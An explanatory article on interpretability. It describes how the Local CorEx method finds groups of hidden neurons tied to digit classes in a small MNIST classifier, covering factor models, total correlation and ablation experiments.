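# Finding groups of neurons tied to an output class with unsupervised latent factors

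## Hidden activations, latent factors and distributed representations

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of it concerns which neurons, the network's simple computing units, contribute to which output. For instance, a researcher may want to know which part of an image classifier matters for recognising a handwritten 4. Training usually spreads the information about a class over many neurons, so studying single neurons seldom answers this question, and some methods look for groups of neurons instead. An unsupervised method finds these groups without labels, using only the values that the neurons produce. It identifies neurons whose values rise and fall together over many inputs and explains this shared variation with a few unobserved variables, called latent factors.

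### A small classifier and its activation matrix

Kerby, White and Moon (2024), in *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, applied a method of this kind, Local CorEx, to a small network. Its inputs come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, which the network receives as a list of 784 numbers. These feed a first hidden layer of about 200 neurons, which feeds a second of about the same size, which feeds ten outputs, one per digit. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output.

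Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (a common choice replaces negative sums with zero). The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels, and then the weights stay fixed. The ten raw output scores are called logits. The network converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing it by the sum of all ten exponentials, so a digit whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

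Suppose someone runs 10,000 images through the network and writes down what one hidden layer does. The table has one row per neuron and one column per image, two million numbers in all, and it is the layer's activation matrix. Here is a miniature one, invented for illustration, with three neurons and three images:

| Neuron | Image of a 4 | Image of a 9 | Image of a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
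| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Local and distributed codes

Every neuron in that table is active for more than one digit. A is active only for 4s and 9s, and B only for 4s and 6s. The activations of any two neurons together identify the digit, but a researcher who checks the neurons one at a time for "the neuron for 4" will not find it, and might wrongly conclude that the layer carries no information about 4s.

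Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a scheme with one computing element for each entity a local representation. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. A layer in which fifty neurons respond to 4s and to nothing else meets the first condition but not the second. It is a local code with redundant copies, which *Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns through STDP* (2018) explicitly allows for. Finding many neurons tied to one class is therefore not enough to establish a distributed representation, and one also has to check what else those neurons help represent.

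The same 2018 paper uses a practical criterion by which a code is local if an observer can infer the category from one neuron alone, and distributed if every neuron is ambiguous on its own. By this criterion, the digit classifier contains both kinds. Its output layer is local by construction, since training pushes each output neuron to respond most strongly to its own digit. Training does not impose this arrangement on the hidden layers.

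It is hard to confirm that a neuron is local, meaning that it codes for only one concept. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), a study of recordings from the human brain, explains that such a neuron stays silent for nearly everything, so the experimenter would have to present stimuli covering a large share of all the concepts the subject knows. The best-known candidate, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recounts. An experimenter can at least try every class when there are only ten digits, but nobody can try every concept with a language model.

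Hinton and his co-authors pointed to generalisation as a reason for a network to use a distributed code. If similar things have similar activity patterns, a weight change that records a fact about chimpanzees, such as that they like onions, partly carries over to gorillas. They also imagined the units divided into subgroups, with one subpattern common to all apes and another that distinguishes one ape from another. This gives some reason to hope that neuron groups can be recovered, because neurons that represent what 4s have in common should change their activity together when the input is a 4.

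Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered a different and less encouraging reason. A network may have more features to represent than it has neurons. They trained very small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five as directions arranged in a pentagon, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. Where it occurs, features cannot match neurons one to one, and some neurons must respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is not universal. Elhage and colleagues point to neurons in image models that cleanly detect curves, but add that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

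### The factor model

Factor analysis is the classical statistical tool for variables that move together, and the methods in later sections are mostly variants of it or alternatives to it. Take one column of the activation matrix, that is, the activations of all d neurons for one input, and subtract each neuron's average. Call the result x. The model supposes that

x = Wz + ε

Here z is a vector of m latent factors, with m much smaller than d. The factors are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. W is a d × m matrix of weights. The noise ε is independent of z and has a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ, so the noise in one neuron is uncorrelated with the noise in any other.

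That last assumption does most of the work. Because z and ε are independent, their covariances simply add, and because the covariance of z is the identity matrix, the covariance of x is

Cov(x) = WWᵀ + Ψ

Ψ contributes only to the diagonal, the variances of single neurons, so every covariance between two different neurons comes from WWᵀ, and therefore from the factors. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), which fits models of this family to language models, describes the same division, with a few factors accounting for the correlations and the remaining variation specific to each dimension. The factor model also has far fewer parameters than a full covariance matrix. For 200 neurons, the full matrix has 20,100 distinct entries, while a model with five factors has 1,000 weights and 200 noise variances.

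The entries of W are the loadings. The loading in row i and column j is the amount neuron i changes when factor j increases by one unit. The neuron group for a factor consists of the neurons with large positive or negative loadings in that factor's column. In a distributed representation, each factor has large loadings on many neurons, and each neuron has large loadings on many factors. The factor model assumes fewer factors than neurons, whereas superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. If Elhage and colleagues' account of superposition holds for a given layer, a handful of factors can capture the main patterns of shared variation in it but cannot list everything the layer represents.

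A second difficulty is purely mathematical. Let Q be any rotation of the factors, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix, and replace W with WQ. Then

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Rotating the factors doesn't change the covariance, so it doesn't change the fit to the data. With one factor, the only possible change is a harmless flip of sign, but with two, rotation can change which neurons are grouped together. Suppose four neurons each have variance 1. Neurons 1 and 2 load 0.9 on the first factor and 0 on the second, and neurons 3 and 4 have the reverse loadings, so the neurons appear to form two groups. After a 45-degree rotation, every loading is 0.64 in size, and the first factor involves all four neurons equally. The covariance is still 0.81 between neurons 1 and 2 and 0 between neurons 1 and 3, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions.

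So a single factor has no meaning until a further rule fixes the rotation. Varimax, a popular rule, picks the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings, which favours a few large loadings with the rest near zero. In the example, it restores the two pairs. *Low Complexity Gaussian Latent Factor Models and a Blessing of Dimensionality* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2018) compares factor analysis with and without varimax for this reason, and proposes a stricter model in which each observed variable depends on exactly one factor. Such rules produce tidy groups but build in an assumption, and a rule that gives each neuron a single factor fits poorly with a code in which neurons have several roles. Shafran and colleagues instead treat the whole space that the factors span as meaningful, and the choice of individual axes as a convention.

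Three methods related to factor analysis appear in later sections. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest total variance and has no separate noise term, so one very noisy neuron can take up a component of its own. Independent component analysis finds combinations of the neurons that are as statistically independent as possible, a stronger condition than zero correlation. Non-negative factorisation writes the activation matrix as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries, so the parts can only add to one another.

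### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

Correlation compares two neurons at a time and measures only linear relationships. Information theory has measures without these limits. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain a variable is. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the value that occurs, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For example, if a digit is equally likely to be 4, 9 or 6, its entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. For continuous variables such as activations, a probability density replaces p.

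Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

In the miniature table, neuron A is active for two of the three digits. When it is active, two equally likely digits remain, with entropy ln 2. When it is silent, the digit must be a 6. The average remaining uncertainty is ⅔ × ln 2 = 0.46 nats, so A shares 1.10 − 0.46 = 0.64 nats with the digit. Neurons A and B together share the full 1.10 nats with the digit.

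Total correlation extends the idea to any number of variables:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. For two variables, it equals the mutual information. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) explains that total correlation is never negative, is zero only if all the variables are independent, and falls to zero when conditioned on a common cause that accounts for all the dependence. That last property suggests searching for latent factors that, once known, leave as little total correlation as possible among the neurons. *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg, 2017) contrasts this search for factors that explain the most dependence with principal component analysis, which finds components that explain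 the most variance.

A small example shows the quantities at work. Three neurons have Gaussian activations with variance 1, every pair has correlation 0.8, and a single factor is responsible for all of it. For Gaussian variables the entropies depend only on the covariances, and Caprioglio, Mediano and Berthouze (2025), in *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems*, derive the total correlation as −½ ln det R, where R is the correlation matrix. For three variables with equal correlations,

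det R = 1 + 2(0.8)³ − 3(0.8)² = 1 + 1.024 − 1.92 = 0.104

TC = −½ ln 0.104 = ½ × 2.263 ≈ 1.13 nats

Calculating from the entropies gives the same answer. A Gaussian variable with variance 1 has entropy ½ ln(2πe), or 1.419 nats, so three of them would have a joint entropy of 4.257 nats if they were independent. Their actual joint entropy is 3.125 nats, which is 1.132 nats lower.

Next, the factor. If all three neurons have the same loading w, the covariance of any two is w², so w² = 0.8 and w = 0.894. The remaining 0.2 of each neuron's variance is noise. Since neuron and factor both have variance 1, the loading is also their correlation. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), a formula that *There and Back Again* (2026) derives from the entropies. Hence

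I(Xᵢ;Z) = −½ ln(1 − 0.8) = ½ × 1.609 ≈ 0.80 nats

Each neuron shares 0.80 nats of information with the factor and 0.51 with each of the other two neurons. Summed over the three neurons, the information shared with the factor is 2.41 nats, more than twice the total correlation, because the neurons carry some of the same information. Ver Steeg and Galstyan's 2014 formula corrects for this overlap by subtracting the 1.28 nats that the three neurons jointly carry about the factor. The result is 1.13 nats, which equals the total correlation, as it must if one factor explains all the dependence among the neurons.

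A neuron that replaces negative sums with zero does not have Gaussian activations, so the formulas above are only approximations. Estimating the joint entropy of 200 neurons directly from data is also very hard, so practical methods use simplified models or bounds.

One factor also cannot produce every kind of dependence. In a one-factor model of three neurons, the product of the three pairwise correlations is (w₁w₂w₃)², which is never negative. In the miniature table, every pair of neurons has a correlation of −0.5, so the product is negative and no single factor fits them, even though they depend on one another (their total correlation is 0.81 nats). Caprioglio and colleagues prove that in weakly coupled Gaussian systems, synergy prevails when all pairwise correlations are negative. Synergy is dependence that appears only when several variables are considered together.

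### What a neuron group can be evidence for

If a fitted factor has large loadings on thirty neurons, that is evidence that those neurons vary together over the inputs in the activation matrix. It doesn't yet show that they are tied to any class, since they might all respond to thick pen strokes, which occur in every digit.

A stronger claim is that the group is associated with a class, meaning that its neurons tend to be active when, for example, the image is a 4 or the logit for 4 is high. Mutual information between the factor and the logit can support this claim, as can comparing the factor's values across classes.

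The claim that the network uses the group to recognise that class is stronger still, and an association with the logit is not enough to establish it. Two sets of neurons may both respond to the crossbar of a 4 and track its logit closely, while one set has outgoing weights so small that it barely affects the later layers. A stronger claim also doesn't always imply the weaker ones. In the miniature table, a network could easily depend on A, B and C for the digit 4, even though a search for one common factor would never group them together.

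Ablation is the usual way to test whether a network uses a group of neurons for a particular class. The experimenter measures the classifier's accuracy on each class, removes the group or fixes its output, leaves every other weight unchanged, and measures again. If the network uses the group specifically for 4s, accuracy on 4s should fall much further than accuracy on other digits. Kerby and colleagues deleted the neurons that shared the most information with a factor, up to 80 at a time, and re-measured accuracy separately for 20 clusters of similar-looking digit images. Comparing classes is essential because removing a large part of a layer may reduce accuracy whichever neurons are removed.

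Removing a neuron can mean setting it to zero or fixing it at its average activation, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the three-neuron layer has a fixed readout in which the logit for 4 is A + B − C, the logit for 9 is A + C − B, and the logit for 6 is B + C − A. This readout classifies all three images correctly. With A set to zero, the image of a 4 scores 1 for both 4 and 6, and the image of a 9 also ties with 6. B and C together still identify every digit, so no information is lost, but the readout relied on A and treats its inactivity as evidence for a 6. With A fixed at its average activation of ⅔, the readout classifies all three images correctly again. A therefore looks indispensable under the first test but unnecessary under the second. Zeroing a neuron may give later layers a misleading signal, while fixing it at its average removes only its variation between images.

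Redundancy also complicates the test. If two neurons carry the same signal and either one is enough, deleting one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time would dismiss both. Testing groups helps because neurons that carry the same signal vary together. A factor model therefore tends to put them in the same group, and ablating the whole group removes them together.

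## How Local CorEx finds neuron groups

Local CorEx groups similar-looking input images into image clusters, then fits latent factors to the activations within one cluster at a time, using a principle called Correlation Explanation (CorEx). Kerby and colleagues posted a preprint on the method in February 2024. That September, Kerby, White and Moon presented a shorter version, *Learning Local Higher-Order Interactions with Total Correlation*, at a signal-processing workshop.

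### The CorEx principle

Ver Steeg and Galstyan proposed the principle in 2014. Let X stand for all the neurons in a layer and Z for a factor. TC(X|Z) is the total correlation that remains among the neurons at a fixed value of Z, averaged over the values of Z. The amount that the factor explains is

TC(X) − TC(X|Z)

and the best factor is the one that makes this difference largest. In the three-neuron example of the previous section, one factor explained all 1.13 nats, which left TC(X|Z) at zero.

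A whole layer needs several factors. The 2014 algorithm searches for the factors and divides the variables into groups at the same time, with one factor per group and no overlap between groups. Ver Steeg and Galstyan say that the search would be feasible even if groups could overlap. They ruled out overlap because the total explained by all the factors is then a lower bound on the total correlation in the data. The limit of one factor per variable, which matters when the variables are neurons, was therefore chosen for convenience in measurement rather than inferred from data.

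The rule can work very well when the data fit it. In a personality survey, about ten thousand people rated fifty statements, each written by psychologists to measure one of five traits. CorEx sorted the statements into exactly the five intended groups without being told how many groups to find. None of the other methods that Ver Steeg and Galstyan tried did this, even though they were given the correct number. Independent component analysis came closest, but it assumes independent factors, and traits like extraversion and agreeableness are correlated. The survey suits the rule because each statement was meant to measure only one trait, but hidden neurons aren't designed to have a single role.

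*Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation* (Li, Ver Steeg and colleagues, 2022) compared CorEx with pairwise measures on six simulated signals, three linked and three independent. CorEx scored 0.83 out of 1 for grouping the signals, partial correlation 0.33 and the simple pairwise measures 0.17. This is weak evidence because there were only six signals and the pairwise results depended on cut-offs set by hand.

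### The Linear CorEx objective

The original algorithm handles only discrete variables, and activations are continuous. Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues (2019), in *Fast structure learning with modular regularization*, derived the version that Kerby and colleagues apply to neurons, called Linear CorEx. It treats the activations as jointly Gaussian and computes the factors as weighted sums of activations plus independent noise:

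z = Wx + ε

In the factor model of the previous section, W converted factors into activations. Here it runs in the other direction, from neurons to factors, so its entries are not loadings. Fitting the model means choosing W to minimise

TC(X|Z) + TC(Z) + Σ Qᵢ

where the sum has one term for each neuron.

TC(X|Z) is the dependence among neurons that the factors do not explain. TC(Z) is the dependence among the factors, and including it discourages two factors from describing the same pattern. Ver Steeg notes in a 2017 overview that independent component analysis minimises TC(Z) alone. When both terms are zero, the data fit a model in which independent factors generate all the dependence among the neurons. Ver Steeg calls this flipping the arrows, because the factors are functions of the neurons but can now be read as their common causes. This reading is only statistical, since first-layer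 activations are actually caused by the pixels and the weights.

These two terms do not solve the rotation problem of ordinary factor analysis. In the previous section's four-neuron example, both terms are zero whether the neurons form two separate pairs or a rotation spreads every neuron over both factors, but the Qᵢ terms distinguish the two cases.

They rest on a theorem that, for Gaussian variables, each neuron depends on just one factor if and only if the first two terms are zero and TC(Z|Xᵢ) is zero for every neuron i. To see why, suppose that a neuron's activation is the sum of two independent factors plus a little noise. If we know that the activation is 3 and the first factor is 2, we can infer that the second factor is close to 1. Fixing the activation therefore makes the factors dependent, so TC(Z|Xᵢ) is above zero. If the neuron depends only on the first factor, its activation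 carries no information about the second, and the factors stay independent.

Qᵢ turns this condition into a penalty. Let μᵢ be the best prediction of neuron i from all the factors, and let νᵢ be the prediction that would be best if TC(Z|Xᵢ) were zero. Then

Qᵢ = ½ log ( E[(Xᵢ − νᵢ)²] / E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)²] )

where E is the average over inputs. No prediction has a smaller mean squared error than μᵢ, so Qᵢ is never negative. It is zero when the two predictions agree, which they do for a neuron with a single factor. Ver Steeg and colleagues obtain νᵢ from the correlations Rⱼᵢ between neuron i and each factor j:

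νᵢ = 1/(1 + rᵢ) × Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ Zⱼ / √E[Zⱼ²], with Bⱼᵢ = Rⱼᵢ / (1 − Rⱼᵢ²) and rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼᵢ Bⱼᵢ

In the neat version of the four-neuron example, each neuron has a correlation of 0.9 with one factor and 0 with the other. The formula gives νᵢ = 0.9Z, which is the best prediction, so the penalty is zero. In the rotated version, the best prediction puts a weight of 0.64 on each factor (with a minus sign for some neurons), but the formula gives a weight of only 0.45. This raises the mean squared error from 0.19 to 0.257, so the penalty is Qᵢ = ½ ln(0.257/0.19) ≈ 0.15 nats per neuron, or 0.61 nats for all four. Minimising the objective therefore selects the two pairs.

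The penalty has a practical benefit too. Computing μᵢ requires a matrix inversion, and adding Qᵢ makes μᵢ cancel out, which leaves

Σᵢ ½ log E[(Xᵢ − νᵢ)²] + Σⱼ ½ log E[Zⱼ²]

Ver Steeg and Galstyan explain in their 2018 derivation that this is an upper bound on the objective without the penalty, and that the bound is tight when every neuron has one factor. It also means the algorithm doesn't have to search all possible groupings, whose number grows very quickly as neurons are added.

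Kerby and colleagues describe their groups as higher-order interactions, meaning relationships among more than two variables, but Linear CorEx detects them only through pairwise correlations. Among three on-off neurons, for example, the third might be active exactly when only one of the first two is active. If the first two are independent and each is active half the time, all three pairwise correlations are zero, so Linear CorEx can't detect the relationship.

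To fit the model, Ver Steeg and colleagues give every variable mean 0 and variance 1, start from random weights and improve them by gradient descent in seven rounds. They add random noise to the data in the first six rounds, reducing it each time, and use the original data in the last. They added the noise after finding, to their surprise, that the algorithm worked better with weak correlations than with very strong ones. They guess that nearly noiseless data create misleading local minima. The procedure is not guaranteed to reach the best solution, so two runs can produce somewhat different groups.

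The method favors one factor per neuron, which may suit a distributed representation poorly, but it doesn't require this. Harutyunyan, Moyer and colleagues (2019) stress in *Efficient Covariance Estimation from Temporal Data* that Linear CorEx fits an approximately modular model, so a neuron can keep a strong connection to several factors if the data support this. Ver Steeg and colleagues also tested the algorithm on synthetic data with about one extra factor for every variable, and it still recovered the groups better as they added variables. However, every variable in these data shared more information with its main factor than with any other. A layer in which neurons have no main factor is a harder case, and Ver Steeg and colleagues concede that the bias "may not be appropriate in all domains".

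### Why the factors are local

Kerby and colleagues' contribution is to fit Linear CorEx separately within each image cluster. They argue that variables often interact differently in different classes, and that a single model for all the data obscures these differences. For example, suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.8 across images of 4s and −0.8 across images of 6s, with the same averages and variances in both classes. Their correlation over an equal mixture of the two is zero, so a single model would miss the strong relationship in each class.

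Pooling can also create correlation. Suppose that two neurons are independent within each class, but both have average activations two within-class standard deviations higher for 4s than for 6s. Over an equal mixture of the two classes, their correlation is 0.5. This correlation can be useful, because neurons that are all more active for 4s are a natural target when looking for the neurons behind that class. A local fit to an image cluster containing only 4s would miss them, because it finds neurons that vary together within the cluster, and a neuron with the same high activation for every image there does not vary. The kind of group the method can find therefore depends on which images are in the cluster.

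Kerby and colleagues illustrated this on raw MNIST pixels, with no network involved, by dividing the images into 24 clusters. One cluster contained mostly 9s (1,898 images) and 4s (1,008). Its first factor picked out the pixels where a 4 would bend, and its second picked out the stem that the two digits share. Another cluster was almost all 7s, and nearly all its factors corresponded to either the stem or the top of the 7. The factors from a single fit to the whole dataset were harder to interpret, though some still resembled parts of digits.

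To form the image clusters, Kerby and colleagues use PHATE, which Moon had earlier developed with biologists to plot data on single cells (Moon, van Dijk and colleagues, 2019, *Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data*). PHATE measures the distance between every two images, treated as lists of pixel values, and converts the distances into the probabilities of a random walk that mostly steps between near neighbours. It then computes where a walk from each image is likely to be after many steps. Two images count as close if their walks have similar probabilities of reaching all the others. PHATE compares the logarithms of these probabilities so that small chances of reaching distant images also matter. Finally, it places the images in a space of few dimensions, preserving these distances as well as possible.

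Kerby and colleagues partition the data in about ten dimensions, as Moon and colleagues did when they grouped cells, because reducing it to the two or three dimensions needed for a plot distorts distances. They then apply k-means, which divides the points into k clusters by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and updating the centres until they stop moving.

The embedding is computed from the images, not the activations, so two 4s that the network treats almost identically may land in different image clusters because one is slanted. Each image cluster also gets its own model, fitted from scratch, so the first factor in one cluster has no built-in connection to the first factor in another. Harutyunyan and colleagues faced a similar problem with time series. They fitted one Linear CorEx model per period, but used data from neighbouring periods in each fit and penalised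 abrupt changes in the weights. Local CorEx doesn't link its models this way, so a user who wants to know whether two image clusters involve the same neurons has to compare the groups afterwards.

### The synthetic test

Nobody knows the true neuron groups in a trained network, so Kerby and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They drew samples from two Gaussian populations, each with known groups of correlated variables. In the "disjoint" setting, the populations had no groups in common, and in the "non-disjoint" setting they shared most of them. A parameter α set the distance between the populations, from a common centre (α = 0) to the greatest separation (α = 1). There were five true groups. Kerby and colleagues fitted between three and seven factors, ran 16 replicates of each set-up and averaged the scores.

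Each true group was paired with the factor whose pattern of mutual information with the variables matched it best, and the match was scored by cosine distance, which is 0 for a perfect match. The table compares a single Linear CorEx model fitted to all the data with Local CorEx, which first split the data in two.

| Groups | Samples per population | Global, α = 0 | Local, α = 0 | Global, α = 1 | Local, α = 1 |
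|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 10 | 0.514 | 0.539 | 0.489 | 0.413 |
| Disjoint | 100 | 0.484 | 0.477 | 0.424 | 0.190 |
| Disjoint | 1,000 | 0.516 | 0.504 | 0.408 | 0.146 |
| Disjoint | 10,000 | 0.526 | 0.140 | 0.412 | 0.142 |
| Mostly shared | 10 | 0.354 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.385 |
| Mostly shared | 100 | 0.207 | 0.254 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Mostly shared | 1,000 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.182 | 0.141 |
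| Mostly shared | 10,000 | 0.189 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.139 |

With disjoint groups, separated populations and 1,000 samples from each, the distance is 0.408 for the global model and 0.146 for the local one. More data do not help the global model, whose distance is still 0.412 with 10,000 samples. The groups that the local model found were nearly always real, and its remaining errors were mostly groups that it missed. When Kerby and colleagues measured instead how closely the leading factors matched some true group, the distance was 0.031 for the local model and 0.401 for the global one.

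Splitting the data helps much less when the populations overlap. At α = 0 with 1,000 samples, the local and global models did about equally poorly on disjoint groups, because each half of the split contained a mix of both populations. Bio CorEx, a slower variant with discrete factors, did better than either when fit globally, with a distance of 0.414. The partition doesn't have to be perfect, since scores improved markedly once about 60% of a cluster came from one population. With 10,000 samples, the local model reached a distance of 0.140 even at α = 0, apparently because PHATE could separate the populations by their correlation patterns alone.

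The local method also does poorly on very small samples, because a split halves the data available to each model. With ten samples per population and mostly shared groups, it did clearly worse than the global method (0.385 against 0.255 at α = 1). Kerby and colleagues call partitioning low-risk if the sample is large enough, and the table supports this.

The test is still easy for Linear CorEx because the data were Gaussian, as the algorithm assumes, and the true groups consisted of pairwise correlations, which it measures. The test shows that splitting the data helps recover groups of this kind, but it cannot show that a hidden layer contains them.

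### Tying a factor to a class

For the digit classifier, Kerby and colleagues run the images from one cluster through the trained network and record the activations of one hidden layer. They then append the ten logits for each image, so a layer of 200 neurons gives a table with 210 variables. Linear CorEx treats all 210 alike. After the fit, they compute the mutual information between each factor and each variable, and use it to rank the logits and the neurons separately. The highest-ranked logits indicate which classes a factor goes with, and the ranked neurons form its group. They don't use the logits to choose which neurons to delete or alter.

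For instance, in an image cluster made up mainly of 4s and 9s, the leading factor of the first hidden layer shared the most information with the logit for 4. The neurons in that factor's group may therefore be the ones the network uses to recognise 4s. Kerby and colleagues then tested this by deleting them.

Mutual information has no sign, however, so a neuron whose activation falls as the logit for 4 rises ranks just as high as one whose activation rises with it. In a cluster of 4s and 9s, the neurons with high mutual information may include some that respond to 9s. It would be more accurate to describe such a group as tied to the difference between 4s and 9s than to 4s alone. A different image cluster might give a different group for the same logit.

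Adding the logits before the fit also affects the factors. Each factor is a weighted sum of all 210 variables, including the logits, so part of its association with a class may come from the logits that went into it. The penalty also applies to the logits and favours solutions in which each logit belongs to one factor. If the network recognises 4s through several separate groups of neurons, this makes the model more likely to identify only one of them. A simple check would be to fit the factors to the neurons alone, then compute their mutual information with the logits.

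### How unsupervised the method is

Kerby and colleagues present Local CorEx as, to their knowledge, the first unsupervised method for analysing groups of hidden neurons in a trained network. The fit uses no digit labels and requires no predefined concept, unlike methods that start from a class and look for the neurons that respond to it.

But labels still influence the result in other ways. The network was trained on labelled images, and its logits are its estimates of those labels, so a factor fitted with the logits uses information from supervised training. Kerby and colleagues also chose their main image cluster because its labels were mixed between 4s and 9s. A local fit needs variation between classes to find neurons that distinguish them, so this was a sensible choice, but an analyst without labels would have had to find a suitable cluster by looking at the images or the logits. Ver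 Steeg's overview mentions a CorEx variant for text in which the user "anchors" a factor to chosen words. Appending logits is milder because it makes class information available without forcing any factor to use it.

The user also chooses several settings, including the number of image clusters. Kerby and colleagues recommend using a two-dimensional PHATE plot to choose this number, and they used 20 for the network. Using more clusters makes each one purer but leaves fewer images in it. They suggest that 50 to 100 images per cluster are enough. With 20 clusters, the 10,000 test images leave an average of 500 per model, which is few for estimating the 21,945 correlations among 210 variables. Linear CorEx was built for such conditions, and Ver Steeg and colleagues found that it estimated covariances best on 32 of 51 real data sets that had fewer samples than variables.

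The number of factors seems to matter less. It had little effect on the scores in the synthetic test, and Ver Steeg and colleagues report that the model can leave extra factors unused. Kerby and colleagues advise keeping only the factors that explain more than a nominal share of the total correlation.

The cut-off for membership is harder to justify. Ver Steeg and colleagues assign each variable to the factor with which it shares the most information, so groups do not overlap. Kerby and colleagues rank the neurons separately for each factor, so one neuron can belong to several groups, as a distributed representation would require. The ranking does not determine where a group should end, so they suggest plotting the mutual information in descending order and stopping where the curve flattens. In the deletion experiments, they instead chose round numbers, 50 or 80 neurons out of about 200,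 so these group sizes do not measure how many neurons the network uses to represent a digit.

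## What deleting the groups did to a digit classifier

Kerby and colleagues tested their neuron groups on one trained MNIST classifier. Of the 20 clusters of test images, they focused on cluster 16, which contains 317 fours, 212 nines and very little else. They then repeated the analysis on cluster 12, which mixes eights and threes.

### Accuracy before any deletion

The intact network's accuracy ranged from 96.57% to 99.64% across the image clusters, with an average of about 98.4% when weighted by cluster size. The table lists the ten clusters that matter for the deletions. The other ten consist mainly of zeros, ones, twos, fives or sevens.

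| Image cluster | Most common digits | Accuracy before deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 sixes, 11 fives | 96.57% |
| 2 | 314 fours, 249 nines | 98.08% |
| 4 | 799 threes, 172 fives, 78 eights | 98.20% |
| 5 | 384 sixes | 99.23% |
| 9 | 461 sevens, 22 nines, 20 twos | 97.07% |
| 10 | 475 nines, 324 fours, 29 sevens | 97.86% |
| 12 | 468 eights, 177 threes, 14 fives | 98.00% |
| 13 | 379 eights, 12 nines, 8 threes | 99.51% |
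| 16 | 317 fours, 212 nines | 98.88% |
| 17 | 359 sixes | 99.17% |

In cluster 16, an accuracy of 98.88% means about six mistakes in roughly 535 images, so almost any drop after a deletion must come from images that the intact network classified correctly.

Handwritten fours and nines look alike, and the image clusters depend on pixels, so no cluster has many fours without many nines. The test set has 982 fours, according to *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017). Clusters 2, 10 and 16 contain 955 of them, along with 936 nines.

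### The deletions

Kerby and colleagues deleted the 50 or 80 top-ranked neurons for each factor, which is the same as fixing their activations at zero, then measured accuracy in all 20 clusters again. The table shows the results for the two leading factors in each hidden layer.

| Factor fitted to | Hidden layer | Logits that go with the factor | Neurons deleted | Image clusters that suffered most |
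|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 16 | First | 4 | 50 | 2, 10, 16 |
| Cluster 16 | First | 0, 2, 6 | 50 | 1, 2, 5, 10, 16, 17 |
| Cluster 16 | Second | 4 | 80 | 2, 10, 16 |
| Cluster 16 | Second | 0, 2, 6 | 50 | 1, 2, 10, 16 (small effect) |
| Cluster 12 | First | 8 | 50 | 12, 13 |
| Cluster 12 | First | 5 | 50 | 2, 10, 12, 13, 16 |
| Cluster 12 | Second | 8 | 50 | 4, 12 |
| Cluster 12 | Second | 4 | 50 | 4, 9, 12 |

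Kerby and colleagues show the size of each drop in charts, each with its own vertical scale, and their text gives no percentages. Deleting the 50 neurons tied to the logit for 4 in cluster 16, a quarter of the first hidden layer, had a "large impact" on the three clusters of fours and nines, while almost all the others were "relatively unaffected". Deleting 80 neurons from the second hidden layer, 40% of that layer, had much the same result.

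In the first hidden layer, deleting the neurons tied to the logits for 0, 2 and 6 had a wider effect. It made the classifier worse on the sixes in clusters 1, 5 and 17, as well as on the fours and nines. Kerby and colleagues are not surprised about the fours and nines, since they fitted the factor to images of those digits. For the sixes, they suggest that a 6 with its middle covered could pass for an unfinished 0. In the second hidden layer, deleting the 50 neurons tied to the same three logits had little effect on any cluster. The most affected clusters contain mainly digits with a horizontal stroke across the middle.

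A factor can thus share information with the logits even though deleting its neurons has little effect. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, give a reason to expect this. They trained 249 small MNIST networks and grouped the neurons in each hidden layer by eight measures of similarity. Four of the measures compare how neurons respond to inputs. The other four compare how changes in the neurons' activations affect the outputs, or measure how those changes interact in their effect on the training loss. Groups based on responses to inputs had little in common with groups based on effects. Local CorEx relies mainly on how neurons respond to inputs, so some of its groups may well have little influence on the output. The effect may also be small because the 150 or so remaining neurons carry the same information.

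The logits are also poor labels for digits that are missing from the image cluster. Cluster 16 has almost no zeros, twos or sixes, so the logits for those digits reflect how much a particular 4 or 9 resembles a 0, 2 or 6. The clusters of actual zeros and twos are not among those worst affected by the deletions in either layer. Cluster 12 is a clearer case. One of its factors in the second hidden layer is associated with the logit for 4, but deleting that factor's neurons mainly hurt clusters of threes, sevens and eights.

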